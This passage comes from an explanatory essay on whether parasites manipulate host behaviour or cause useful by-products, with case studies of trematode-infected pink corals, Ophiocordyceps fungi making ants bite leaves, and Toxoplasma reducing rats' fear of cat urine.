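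A change in the host's behaviour may also benefit the parasite by chance. *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* (Jensen, Weidner and colleagues, 2023) describes a mathematical model of a young fish whose parasite cannot manipulate it. The parasite only takes energy, at a fixed proportion of the fish's metabolic rate, up to 75 per cent. Each week the fish sets the levels of three hormones, which control its appetite, growth and metabolism. To eat more, the fish must swim more in view of predators, and when it is using most of its oxygen it has less to spare for escape. Growth makes the fish safer later, because fewer predators can swallow a large fish. For each body length, energy reserve and food supply, the model calculates which hormone levels give the fish the best chance of surviving to adulthood.

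In the model, a fish's best response to infection is to raise all three hormones. Infected fish forage more, grow faster and take more risks, and predators eat more of them. Researchers who found such fish in a lake would recognise several standard signs of manipulation, and some of the changes do raise the parasite's fitness. Yet every change is part of the fish's own best response to the energy it loses to the parasite. The model doesn't show how often this happens in real lakes, but it shows that an energy drain alone is enough to produce these signs.

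### The revision of 2010 and the pink corals

In his 2010 review, Poulin kept only the fitness criterion and added that the change must have a genetic basis. On this view, complexity, apparent fit to a purpose and independent origin are at best hints that a change is adaptive. Side effects that help the parasite count as adaptive, because selection will favour parasites that cause more of them, whatever their origin, and because every adaptation began as a chance mutation.

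A Hawaiian reef coral, *Porites compressa*, is a good test of this revision. A coral colony consists of many small connected animals called polyps. Trematode larvae form cysts in some of them, and those polyps swell and turn pink. Greta Aeby identified the parasite by feeding infected coral to a butterflyfish, *Chaetodon multicinctus*, which hosts the adult worms (*A Digenean Metacercaria from the Reef Coral, Porites compressa*, 1998). All the wild fish examined were infected, with an average of 6.5 worms each.

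The parasite does seem to benefit. In *Behavioral and Ecological Relationships of a Parasite and Its Hosts* (1991), Aeby caged some corals to keep fish away and left others open. On the open corals the number of cysts fell markedly, presumably because fish ate them, and healthy polyps replaced the infected ones. In *Trade-offs for the butterflyfish, Chaetodon multicinctus, when feeding on coral prey* (2002), Aeby found that the fish also got more tissue per bite from swollen polyps, which may explain why they choose food that infects them.

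The pink, however, comes from the coral. Palmer, Roth and Gates (2009) traced it to a red fluorescent protein, in a study of pigments that may be part of an inflammation-like response in corals. A related species, *Porites lobata*, turns pink where it is diseased or injured. *Expression and Characterization of a Bright Far-red Fluorescent Protein* (2020) reports that the red fluorescence in that species is concentrated around what appear to be immune cells. Wounds turn pink without any trematode, so the colour is probably a general response to damage.

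Whether the pink polyps count as manipulation depends on whose genes must supply the genetic basis. If the trematode's genes need only account for the presence of an irritating larva, then colour that attracts any extra fish is manipulation. Heil's definitions are stricter. He calls a change "induction" if it follows an encounter with another organism but is under the host's own genetic control, and "manipulation" if it is under the other organism's control. By these definitions, the colour is an induced response.

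The swelling may have a different cause from the colour, so it should be judged separately. The swelling also gives the fish a larger bite, so the colour may do nothing for the trematode. To find out, researchers would have to offer the fish pink polyps that are not swollen.

The coral may also benefit from being grazed, because a colony can survive losing polyps and grazing removes infected ones. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, a review of insects' defences, allows for changes that benefit host and parasite at once, and the change in the coral could be one of these. The evidence that the coral benefits is mixed. Infected corals grew only half as much as uninfected ones, but Aeby found no significant difference in growth between corals that fish could reach and corals in cages.

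Biologists also can't count the corals' parasites as several examples of convergence. *Intermediate host switches drive diversification among the largest trematode family* (Martin, Sasal and colleagues, 2018) moved the trematode to a new genus, *Polypipapiliotrema*. What had looked like one species turned out to be at least five (Daily Parasite, 2019). If all of them turn polyps pink, they probably inherited the effect from one ancestor that lived in coral, so the effect counts as one origin.

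### Present benefit and selected function

Biologists had argued about useful side effects long before the revision. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams used "function" for what selection had shaped a trait to do, and "effect" for anything else the trait does, however useful. When a fox walks to a henhouse through deep snow, it packs down a path that makes later trips easier. We don't conclude that foxes' feet evolved to pack snow, because walking and running are enough to explain them.

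In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a feature that selection did not build for its present use. Their examples include the gaps between the bones of a baby's skull, which help it through the birth canal but are also found in young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the distinction more exact in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a toy in which balls fall through layers with progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, since they get through, but selection *for* smallness, since they get through because of their size.

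Heil gives an example of how the distinction matters for parasites. Sap-sucking insects carry many plant viruses between plants, and infected plants often have more amino acids in their sap, which attracts the insects. The plant may be moving amino acids out of infected tissue to save them, or into it to build defences. The virus may be drawing them in only to make its own proteins. Or selection may have favoured viruses that enrich the sap because this attracts insects.

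Heil accepts only the last of these as classical manipulation. Under the revised criterion, a virus that merely draws in amino acids to make proteins would also count, because its genes enrich the sap and the enrichment helps it spread. In Sober's terms, selection for protein production has resulted in selection of viruses that enrich the sap.

### Direct selection and correlated response

The multivariate breeder's equation, which the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande developed in the late 1970s, states the same distinction in numbers. Take a parasite like the one in the fish model, and suppose now that parasites differ genetically in how much energy they drain. Hosts that lose more energy take more risks. The parasites therefore have two traits, the drain and the risk-taking that they cause in their hosts. The equation is

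change = **G** × **β**

where **G** is a table of the genetic variances of the two traits and the covariance between them, and **β** lists the strength of selection on each trait. Selection on a trait here means how much a parasite's relative fitness rises when that trait increases by one unit and the other stays the same. Written out, the change in one generation is:

- change in drain = (variance of drain × selection on drain) + (covariance × selection on risk-taking)
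- change in risk-taking = (covariance × selection on drain) + (variance of risk-taking × selection on risk-taking)

If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.6 and selection on drain is 0.5, with no selection on risk-taking, then direct selection raises drain by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Risk-taking also rises, by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as a correlated response, although it doesn't benefit the parasite. The table adds other strengths of selection, all invented.

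| Selection on drain | Selection on risk-taking | Change in drain | Change in risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The size of a behavioural change is a poor guide to its cause. Risk-taking rises more as a pure by-product (0.30) than when selection favours it alone (0.20). It can rise even when it harms the parasite, as it does when selection on risk-taking is −0.2, for instance because most of the predators are dead-end hosts.

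Measurements of fitness can mislead in the same way. If selection acts only on how much a parasite drains its host, parasites whose hosts take more risks will still leave more offspring on average, because those parasites also tend to drain more. To isolate the effect of the behaviour, researchers have to change it without changing anything else about the infection, for instance by painting the gasters of healthy ants red and recording whether birds take them.

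Knowing the single gene behind a behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty. Heil points out that *egt*, the virus gene that makes infected caterpillars climb, also stops them from moulting, so they feed for longer. A longer-lived, better-fed caterpillar could well produce more virus, and selection might have favoured the gene for that reason even if climbing brought the virus no benefit.

### Arguments for and against the revision

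One argument for the revised criterion is that it is easier to test. Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, and nobody can now measure the selection that acted on hairworms millions of years ago, but a predation test can be done in a summer. The equation also supports Poulin. If parasites differ genetically in the behaviour they cause, at least partly independently of their other traits, and the behaviour itself raises fitness, then selection is favouring it now. A behaviour that began as an accident but meets those conditions is becoming an adaptation. And if the genetic correlation between two traits is perfect, so that no parasite can have one without the other, their benefits add up and favour the same genes.

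It is important that the behaviour itself raises fitness, but the revision doesn't guarantee this if "genetic basis" means only that the parasite's genes play some part. Every effect of an infection depends on the parasite's genes, so the criterion is then so easy to meet that calling a change manipulation does little to explain why it exists. When people say that a worm manipulates an ant, they usually mean to explain the ant's strange behaviour, but the worm's benefit can't explain that behaviour if it is an unselected side effect.

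A parasite may also have only recently begun to benefit from a behaviour. If people stock a pond with trout, a parasite whose host has always been sluggish may start to gain from that sluggishness. The revised criterion would reclassify the behaviour as manipulation within a season, before selection has had time to act.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has recently maintained it. Biologists who apply this definition to parasites can ignore ancient origins but still need to show a history of selection. They could test for it by removing the predators that transmit a parasite and breeding the parasite for many generations. A behaviour that selection was maintaining should weaken, provided that causing it has some disadvantage for the parasite, while a by-product should last as long as the trait that produces it.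 Present benefit is probably enough for ecologists who want to know how a parasite affects a food web, but explaining why the behaviour exists also requires evidence about selection.

### Tinbergen's questions and the null hypothesis

Bhattarai and colleagues (2021), in *The Adaptiveness of Host Behavioural Manipulation Assessed Using Tinbergen's Four Questions*, recommend returning to a wider range of evidence. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen listed four things that a full explanation of any behaviour must cover: the mechanism that produces it, its development during the animal's life, its value for survival and reproduction, and its evolutionary history. The first two are proximate causes and the last two are ultimate causes. Bhattarai and colleagues match the four one to one with Poulin's criteria and argue that a judgement about adaptation must consider both kinds of cause.

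A gain in fitness belongs naturally with adaptive value, and independent origin with evolutionary history. Complexity fits best with mechanism, because it matters how many separate things the parasite does. Fit to a purpose, when it concerns timing, is partly a matter of development. Applied to the pink corals, the scheme looks like this:

| Tinbergen's question | Poulin's criterion | The pink polyps |
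|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Complexity | The coral makes the red protein; the swelling may have another cause |
| Development | Fit to a purpose | Manipulation should begin when the larvae can infect a fish |
| Adaptive value | Gain in fitness | Cysts disappear where fish can graze, so the parasite probably gains |
| Evolutionary history | Independent origin | Damaged coral turns pink without trematodes; the parasite species share an ancestor |

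This approach keeps a good answer to one question from standing in for a missing answer to another. The trematode probably benefits, but the mechanism and the history suggest that the colour is the coral's own response. But the approach has no rule for weighing conflicting answers, so biologists would still have to decide which matters most in calling something "manipulation".

Heil requires that the parasite's genes control the change, that the change raise the parasite's fitness by improving its transmission, and that it lower the host's fitness. A benefit to the parasite is not enough, because many host responses work against whole classes of parasites, and a few parasites may profit from them by coincidence. Such a response can persist as long as it protects hosts from the other parasites. Requiring harm to the host would exclude cases like the coral, if the colony does turn out to benefit,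 and some cases that other biologists regard as manipulation.

His most useful suggestion is that researchers should state a null hypothesis about how an infected host would behave if the parasite did nothing to steer it. Healthy animals are the wrong comparison because sickness itself changes behaviour. For the malaria mosquitoes, the heat-killed bacteria provided a suitable comparison. The fish model of Jensen and colleagues provides a theoretical one by predicting how much more a fish would forage because of energy loss alone. Only a change beyond that would need another explanation.

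However, evidence about mechanism is scarce. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, complain that most studies of mechanism never connect the parasite's arrival with the physiological changes they measure in the host. A change in brain chemistry may come directly from the parasite or from the illness it causes, and they think researchers have relied on plausible stories to explain the connection.

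### By-products as a first stage

Some biologists now argue that it is misleading to treat by-products and manipulation as strict alternatives, because by-products may evolve into manipulation. Parasites from unrelated groups live in their hosts' nervous systems and affect similar nerve pathways. A larva may first lodge in a nerve centre for shelter and disturb the host's behaviour by being there. If the disturbance sometimes helps transmission, selection can start to refine it. In the barnacles that parasitise crabs, such as *Sacculina*, contact with the host's nerves appears to have been fundamental to the evolution of the whole group.

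*Parasites: evolution's neurobiologists* (Adamo 2013) suggests immune defences as another possible starting point, because a parasite that already alters its host's immune signals to stay alive may need only a small further step to alter behaviour. This route is plausible, but Adamo acknowledged that there was no definitive example of a parasite taking over the connections between immune signals and behaviour.

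The breeder's equation shows how the two stages would combine if the variances and covariance stayed the same as before. For ten generations, selection of 0.5 acts on drain alone, and risk-taking rises by 3 units as a by-product. Then a predator that can transmit the parasite moves into the lake, and drain reaches a level at which any further increase harms the parasite as much as it helps. Selection of 0.2 now acts on risk-taking alone, and ten more generations add 2 units. Of the 5 units, 3 came from correlated response and 2 from direct selection. A biologist who arrived at the end could correctly show that the behaviour benefits the parasite and that selection favours it, although most of the behaviour evolved before it benefited the parasite.

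## Ophiocordyceps fungi and the ant's final bite

Some species of *Ophiocordyceps*, a genus of fungi that infect insects, make the ants they infect bite a leaf, twig or thorn shortly before dying. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the body and sheds spores, which infect other ants. The lancet fluke needs a grazing mammal to eat its ant, but the fungus can reproduce without the ant being eaten. It does most of its growing after the ant dies, so it can reproduce only if the body stays in a suitable place for weeks.

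Field biologists have studied the bite most closely in southern Thailand, in *Camponotus leonardi*, a carpenter ant that nests in the rainforest canopy. Its parasite belongs to the *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* group, in which each species tends to infect one kind of ant.

### From infection to spores

Ants pick up spores while foraging. The spores stick to the cuticle, germinate and grow through it into the body. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target* (Dopp and de Bekker, 2025) describes how, over the next two or three weeks, the ant loses its daily foraging rhythm, walks about without direction and communicates less with its nestmates. Then it leaves the nest. If it died inside, its nestmates would remove the body before the fungus's stalk could mature, which takes more than a week.

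Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed ants through their last hours. They searched low plants for lone workers, because healthy ants of this species keep to trails and rarely come down from the canopy. They watched twelve for a total of 20 hours and later confirmed that all of them carried the fungus. The ants wandered, had whole-body convulsions at irregular intervals, often fell to the ground, and then climbed another small plant. For comparison, the team took thirteen ants from a trail and put them on the forest floor. A spider caught one, and the others headed back up to the canopy, typically within half an hour and without convulsing.

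Hughes and colleagues suggest that the convulsions help the fungus by keeping the ant from getting home. But an ant with failing nerves would also fall over, so comparing infected ants with healthy ones can't show whether the convulsions are more than a side effect of nerve failure. Ants dying of a fungus that doesn't cause biting would be a better comparison. The team also found its ants by their odd behaviour, so it would have missed any infected ants that behaved normally.

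The bite is abrupt. An ant that had wandered for hours, crossing about a hundred leaves, clamped its jaws on the underside of a leaf within minutes. The sixteen timed bites clustered around noon, when the sun was near its highest point. The jaws cut into the vein on 27 of the 29 leaves examined. The ants could live for up to six hours after biting, but they did not let go.

Researchers sectioned the heads of ten biting ants and found them filled with fungal cells. The cells lay between the fibres of the jaw muscles and around the brain, but had not entered the fibres or the brain. Many muscle fibres had stretched or come away from the head wall, and they had lost much of the machinery that supplies energy and calcium for contraction. Muscles in that state probably cannot open the jaws again, so the ant hangs on after death. Infected ants had groomed themselves normally in the hours before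 the bite, so the jaws fail late. Because all ten ants were already biting, the sections cannot show whether the wasting began before or after the bite.

Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, photographed 24 freshly dead ants every day for nine days. Within a day of death, fungal threads emerged from the joints, and threads from the feet glued the ant to the leaf. The stalk began to grow from the back of the head as early as the second day. By the end of a week it was about 10 millimetres long, nearly twice the length of the ant, and the structure that produces sexual spores was starting to form on the side of the stalk. The fungus shoots these heavy spores over roughly a square metre of ground below. Because healthy ants seldom walk there, it has to keep producing spores for a long time, and it seems to live off carbohydrate it stores inside the body.

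### Moving the bodies

The same team tested whether the place of death matters. They mapped 51 dead carpenter ants in three plots, each two metres square, in patches of forest where infected ants were especially common. Every ant hung under a leaf, at a mean height of 25 centimetres. The midrib had been bitten by 63 per cent of the ants, a side vein by 35 per cent and the leaf margin by 2 per cent. Healthy ants nested about 15 metres higher, where the air was hotter, drier and more changeable.

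Later descriptions make the height sound more exact than it was. Hughes and colleagues give it as 25 plus or minus 3 centimetres, but the 3 is the uncertainty of the average. The standard error of 2.46 centimetres for 51 ants implies a standard deviation of about 18 centimetres, so some ants must have died well below or well above the mean.

Andersen and colleagues took sixteen newly dead infected ants off their leaves and laid them on the ground, next to seven healthy ants killed by freezing. Within a day, all the frozen ants and fourteen of the infected ones had vanished, probably through scavenging or heavy rain. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two, which then vanished too. The team moved seven more infected ants, still attached to their leaves, to a sheltered board 15 metres up a tree. All seven stayed in place, but the fungus turned grey instead of brown, stopped growing after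 two weeks and never formed a stalk.

The canopy result is good evidence that the fungus cannot reproduce well where healthy ants live, but seven bodies are too few to show how badly it does there. If the fungus succeeded on a third of canopy bodies, all seven would still fail about 6 per cent of the time. The ground result is harder to interpret. Losing a body reduces the fungus's reproduction, because a vanished body sheds no spores, but only two bodies remained to show how the fungus grows there.

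Neither result shows that 25 centimetres is the best height. Humidity and temperature were broadly similar from the ground up to a metre, and nobody put a body at 60 centimetres or a metre. The team also didn't move any bodies and return them to leaves at the original height, which would have shown whether handling harmed the fungus.

The experiment also began after the ants had died, so it tested whether the location helps the fungus, not what caused the ants' behaviour. To test the cause, researchers would need a strain of the fungus that infects ants without making them bite. They could then see where those ants die and how many spores the fungus produces there.

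Loreto, Elliot and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, tested whether the fungus could develop inside the nest, where a sick ant might otherwise die. In Brazil they buried 28 freshly killed ants of another carpenter ant species in nest material for ten days, half with live ants and half without. The live ants removed nine of their fourteen bodies, and the fungus failed to grow a proper stalk on the other five. Without live ants, it did not grow at all on eight bodies and produced short, twisted stalks on six. So the nest is unsuitable for the fungus even when no ants clear out the dead. This team also had no control group of bodies that were moved and put back, but they report that they routinely handle bodies without affecting the fungus.

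Light also matters. PPBio's *Camponotus sp*, a page from a Brazilian biodiversity research programme, summarises an experiment in which biologists used screens to shade half of each of several patches where infected ants die. Fewer ants died in the shaded halves, fewer of those produced fruiting bodies (the spore-bearing structures), and the ants there seemed to have climbed higher. This links the ant's behaviour to the fungus's needs more directly than the relocations do, because the same change affected both. The screens also made the air slightly more humid, so light may not be the whole explanation.

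### A peptide that dulls the sense of smell

*The First of Us*, a 2025 preprint by Beckerson, Werner and colleagues, identifies a molecule that may help a fungus change an ant's behavior. The team studied *Ophiocordyceps camponoti-floridani*, which infects carpenter ants in Florida. From the proteins that this fungus probably secretes, they picked one whose gene was about 350 times as active during the ants' final climb as in fungus grown without an ant. It is a peptide, or very short protein, with a predicted shape like that of some nerve toxins. Related fungi, including a species that infects caterpillars, have similar genes.

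To find out what the peptide binds to, the team tested it against proteins from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm that is much easier to study genetically than an ant. They did this in yeast cells engineered to grow on a particular medium only if two proteins inside them stick together. The peptide bound to two of the worm's scramblases, proteins that move fats from one side of a cell membrane to the other and that, in flies and mice, also affect how nerve cells release their signals. It also bound to one of the three scramblases found in ants.

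Worms that ate bacteria making the peptide, or that made it themselves, bent their bodies less as they crawled. If the peptide works by blocking the scramblase, worms without a working scramblase should move in the same way. These worms also tended to bend less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tests therefore show that the peptide affects worms' movement, but it remains uncertain whether it does so by blocking the scramblase.

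The evidence for that link is better in ants. The researchers injected healthy ants with the peptide and put them near a pad soaked in citronella oil, which repels insects. These ants spent more time close to the pad than ants injected with an extract that lacked the peptide, and so did ants in which the researchers had suppressed the scramblase gene. Ants that received the peptide also touched each other less with their antennae and clustered less with their nestmates. Carpenter ants recognise one another largely by smell, so a weaker sense of smell could explain why infected ants drop out of colony life.

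That would account for an early part of the sequence. The team detected no change in how the injected ants moved, and did not test climbing or biting. The injected dose may also differ from the amount of peptide in an infected ant. The most direct test would be to delete the gene from the fungus and see whether infected ants keep their normal social contacts, as Hoover and colleagues did with *egt* in the virus that makes caterpillars climb.

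### What remains unexplained

Nobody knows why the ants bite veins. Hughes and colleagues propose that a vein triggers the bite because it stands out from the leaf surface, but they did not test this. They also could not explain why the Thai ants tended to die on the north-northwest side of a plant. That tendency was loose and may have more to do with light than with direction.

The behaviour does not always happen at noon. In the laboratory infections reported in *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* (Will, Attardo and de Bekker, 2023), Florida ants climbed around dawn, most often two and a half hours before the lights came on. Dopp and de Bekker hypothesise that the fungi interfere with the insect's internal clock.

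The fungus appears to act on the brain from outside, since microscopy has found no fungal cells within it. Will and colleagues found indirect signs that infected ants process dopamine differently, but they compared climbing ants with healthy ones, so some of the differences may just reflect severe illness. Of their 39 infected ants, 23 climbed and 16 died of the infection without being seen to climb. Comparing these two groups would be a better test, because any chemical changes that cause climbing should be weaker or absent in the ants that weren't seen climbing.

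### Fungal DNA in Amazonian mosses

Ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* nearly always die in the same kind of place, which differs between species. Some die on palm leaves, some on thorns and others in carpets of moss. The mycologist João Araújo told the BBC that he had long thought this was not random (Biernath, 2026, *Fungos zumbis são vegetarianos?*). He suggested that a student, Tales Alves-Júnior, investigate. Alves-Júnior, Araújo and colleagues published the result in July 2026 as *Metabarcoding reveals a hidden endophytic stage of the 'zombie-ant' fungus*.

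The team collected infected ants and other insects attached to mosses and liverworts in a forest reserve near Manaus. They sequenced fungal DNA from eleven of the ants, from the plant at each bite, and from plants at least 5 centimetres away. They also sampled plants at least 10 metres from any infected body. They sterilised the surface of every sample before extracting DNA. *Ophiocordyceps* accounted for about one in eight of the fungal sequences they could identify. It turned up in all three sets of plants, including the distant ones, and some of the species specialise in infecting particular ants.

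Pensoft Publishers' announcement, *Amazonian 'zombie' fungus harbours a hidden stage inside forest mosses* (2026), presents this as a fungus living inside plants. The DNA doesn't establish that, because it could come from dormant spores. Alves-Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that one of the mosses, *Octoblepharum*, has dead, water-storing cells that could trap spores and shield them from sterilisation. They point out that they also found the fungus in plants without such cells, but most of those were liverworts of the family Lejeuneaceae, many of which hold water in small pockets on their leaves, where spores might also survive.

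The team also counted as few as two DNA reads as a match between an ant's fungus and a plant's, so stray DNA could explain some matches. Staining plant tissue to look for living fungal threads would be a much better test.

If the fungus does grow in moss, biologists may have misjudged the function of the death site. They usually consider a site good if the stalk matures there and spores fall on passing ants. A fungus that can also live in plants might benefit from spreading from the ant into the moss, where it could survive when ants are scarce. The moss might also be where fungi find mates, since some *Ophiocordyceps* species need a partner of a different mating type to reproduce sexually. In either case, counting stalks would underestimate the benefit of a site, because an ant's body might still have passed on the fungus even if the stalk failed. Araújo also suggests that the plant may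 be involved in the manipulation itself, but the study doesn't test this.

The presence of the fungus in distant plants weakens these ideas. If it is already common in moss throughout the forest, one more dead ant adds little, and its presence can't explain why an ant bites one patch of moss and not another. There is also a simpler explanation for deaths in moss. Andriolli, Cardoso Neto and colleagues (2024), in *With the dead under the mat*, followed more than 4,000 dead ants for over a year in the Amazon and found that bodies under moss on tree trunks stayed in place longest. A body that lasts longer can release spores for longer, whether or not the fungus enters the plant.

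Most infected ants in the Manaus reserve don't die in moss. Cardoso Neto, Leal and Baccaro (2019), in *Temporal and spatial gradients of humidity shape the occurrence*, counted 4,277 infected ants there. Three in five belonged to *Camponotus atriceps*, which mainly bites the leaves and thorns of palms. About a tenth were infected by the fungi known for sending ants into moss. So an explanation of the death site that depends on moss would not cover most of these ants, unless the fungus also lives in palms.

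### How the case meets the four criteria

The case for selected manipulation is strong on Poulin's first criterion, complexity. One severe illness could cause wandering, convulsions and wasted muscles, but we would not expect illness alone to make an ant bite the underside of a leaf, which healthy ants of this species never do. Leaving the nest is the step most likely to be a host response. Jürgen Heinze and Bartosz Walter reported in 2010 that dying workers of another ant species leave their nests even without an infection, perhaps because this protects the colony from disease. With *Ophiocordyceps*, leaving seems to expose the colony to infection instead. The fungus could not mature inside the Brazilian nests, so an ant that died there would not have harmed the colony, but Loreto and colleagues found infected bodies on plants beside all 17 nests they examined. Leaving may be a general response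 that evolved against other diseases, and the fungus may benefit from it.

The ants' behaviour broadly fits a purpose, since they die outside the nest, fixed in place and above the ground, as the fungus requires. But the exact height and the vein look less important than the Thai study suggested. In Brazil, ants infected with related fungi die at average heights of 60 to 180 centimetres, and many bite thorns or leaf edges. Some of this variation may be adaptive. Cardoso Neto and colleagues found that two common species of carpenter ant died higher up when the air was more humid, but a third species died higher in drier parts of the forest. Almost any pattern of heights could pass for a good fit unless biologists make a prediction for each species in advance.

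One piece of evidence for independent origin is that *Pandora*, a fungus whose last common ancestor with *Ophiocordyceps* lived more than 500 million years ago, also makes European wood ants behave strangely at particular times of day. That may reflect how ants respond to fungi in general. The change within *Ophiocordyceps* is stronger evidence. Alves-Júnior and colleagues cite research showing that leaf biting came first, in evergreen forests, and that twig biting evolved from it convergently, probably because twigs last through seasonal changes that leaves do not. A longer-lasting perch can't help a dead ant, so selection on the fungus best explains the shift.

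The manipulation probably increases the fungus's fitness, but researchers have not fully measured the gain. The fungus did badly in bodies moved to the canopy or the nest. However, the researchers recorded whether a stalk grew, not how many ants caught the fungus. Stalk growth may not match infections, because many bodies with stalks never release spores. Andersen, Ferrari and colleagues report in *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* (2012) that other parasites often attack the fungus and stop it reproducing. If they attack more often at some heights than at others, the site with the most stalks may not be where the fungus infects the most ants.

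## Toxoplasma and the rodent's fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats, both wild and domestic. Infected rats and mice lose some of their fear of cat urine, which would seem to help the parasite get into a cat. This has made *Toxoplasma* the standard example of host manipulation in mammals. The main uncertainty about the zombie-ant fungi is how much the final bite helps the fungus, but with *Toxoplasma* biologists also disagree about what changes in the host. Some experiments suggest that infection removes the fear of cats in particular, and others that it makes rodents less fearful in general.

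### A life cycle that can continue without cats

An infected cat sheds oocysts, tough egg-like capsules that can stay infectious for years, in its faeces. When a rodent or another animal swallows them, the parasite multiplies quickly and spreads through the body. The immune system soon controls this acute phase. The remaining parasites form cysts, mainly in brain and muscle, where they divide slowly and may last for the rest of the host's life. If a cat eats the animal, the parasites leave their cysts, reproduce sexually in the cat's gut, and form new oocysts.

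The parasite can also spread without a cat. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, explain that any warm-blooded animal can catch it by eating cysts in infected flesh, and that a pregnant female can pass it to her young. Male rats carry it in their semen. Infection also makes male rats more attractive to females, according to *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* (2014), which could help the parasite spread by mating.

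The parasitologist Joanne Webster found that these routes can sustain an infection in a rat colony for years. *Who makes the decisions?* (Webster 2025) describes a colony near Oxford that began with six wild rats and had no contact with cats for about three years. About 35 per cent of its rats had antibodies to *Toxoplasma*, the same share as among wild rats nearby. Webster thinks most of the infected rats caught the parasite from their mothers before birth, though some may have eaten infected rats or insects carrying oocysts.

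Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013), in *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, argue from such evidence that selection for reaching cats may be too weak to have produced manipulation. An example with invented figures shows how transmission to pups could weaken this selection. If one infected rat in ten ends up in a cat, and each of those cats causes ten new infections, an infected rat leads to one new infection on average. A parasite that doubles the rate at which cats catch its rat raises the share caught to two in eleven and the expected number of new infections to 1.82, a gain of 82 per cent. If an infected rat also passes the parasite to two pups during an average life, and a shorter life reduces this number in proportion, the total rises only from 3 to 3.64, a gain of 21 per cent.

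Spread between rodents weakens selection for reaching cats, but it doesn't reverse it unless staying in the rat leads to as many new infections as reaching a cat. That seems unlikely where cats are common, because a cat sheds oocysts in great numbers. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, adds that the parasite reaches grazing animals, which don't catch it by eating meat, through cats, and that it can recombine its genes only in cats.

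The critics also pointed to the parasite's DNA, which shows much cloning and little mixing of genes. In *The Great Puppet-Master Debate* (Zimmer 2013), the biologist Michael Eisen replies that a parasite with little use for sex would not have kept so much genetic machinery for it. The DNA is also weak evidence because a single strain can produce both kinds of sex cell. If a cat eats one infected mouse, the parasite can mate with its own clone, and the offspring's DNA will look as though no mating took place.

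### Rats that approach cat urine

Laboratory rats avoid cat urine even when their ancestors have not met a cat for hundreds of generations. In 2000 Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald reported in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* that infection reduces this aversion. Each rat spent a night in an outdoor pen two metres square, with a nest box in every corner. One box smelled of the rat's own bedding, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine, and the fourth contained fresh woodchips and water. The rabbit urine was a control for the smell of a harmless mammal. The people who scored the videos did not know which rats carried the parasite. Uninfected rats avoided the cat corner, but infected rats did not, and some preferred it.

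Webster argues that general illness can't explain the result, because much else about the rats stays the same. In a colony of 36 free-ranging rats, the same three biologists found that infection had no effect on social rank or mating success (*Parasite-altered behaviour*, 1995), though infected rats were quicker to explore new things. In later studies, infected and uninfected rats responded alike to the odours of dogs, mink and foxes. This is good evidence of specificity only if the uninfected rats clearly avoided those odours, because otherwise there was little fear for infection to remove.

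Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, tested whether infected laboratory rats and mice lose more than their fear of cats. Infected rats froze as much as healthy ones when they heard a tone they had learned to associate with an electric shock. They were no bolder in an open arena and learned a water maze equally well. Infected mice were as wary as healthy mice of food with an unfamiliar smell.

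In the main test, ten infected and ten uninfected rats each explored a circular arena with bobcat urine in one quarter and rabbit urine in the opposite quarter. A rat that wandered at random would spend 25 per cent of its time in each quarter.

| | Time near bobcat urine | Time near rabbit urine |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfected rats | 10.4% | 23.0% |
| Infected rats | 16.6% | 9.9% |

Vyas and colleagues calculated how each rat divided its time between the quarters scented with bobcat and rabbit urine, and concluded that infection had turned aversion to bobcat urine into mild attraction. But the infected rats still spent less time near bobcat urine than chance would predict. They appeared attracted to it by this measure partly because they spent less than half as much time near rabbit urine as the uninfected rats did. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that infection leaves the response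 to rabbit urine unchanged. The loss of aversion is well supported, but the attraction is less certain.

Infected rats also showed fear when the smell was more realistic. They avoided a towel and collar that smelled of cat almost as completely as uninfected rats did, although infected mice approached a collar that a cat had worn. A live cat is presumably more frightening than its collar, so an infected rat that tolerates a few drops of cat urine may still run from the cat itself.

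To look for a cause in the brain, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats*, exposed infected and uninfected male rats to bobcat urine or to a female in heat behind a divider. They counted the cells containing c-Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after they have been active. In the infected rats, cat urine activated part of the medial amygdala, a region that responds to potential mates, about as strongly as a female did in uninfected rats. They conclude that the parasite replaces fear with a kind of sexual attraction.

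The counts don't fully support that. The region that normally drives defence against predators was also more active in the infected rats, so infection had not switched off the defensive response. The mating region was smaller in infected rats, and since House and colleagues measured active cells per unit of area, shrinkage alone could have raised the density. But shrinkage should also have raised it in the infected rats that were near a female, where it didn't change significantly. The response to cat urine is therefore probably real, but activity in a brain region doesn't show what the rat feels or why it approaches.

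### Do cats catch more infected rodents?

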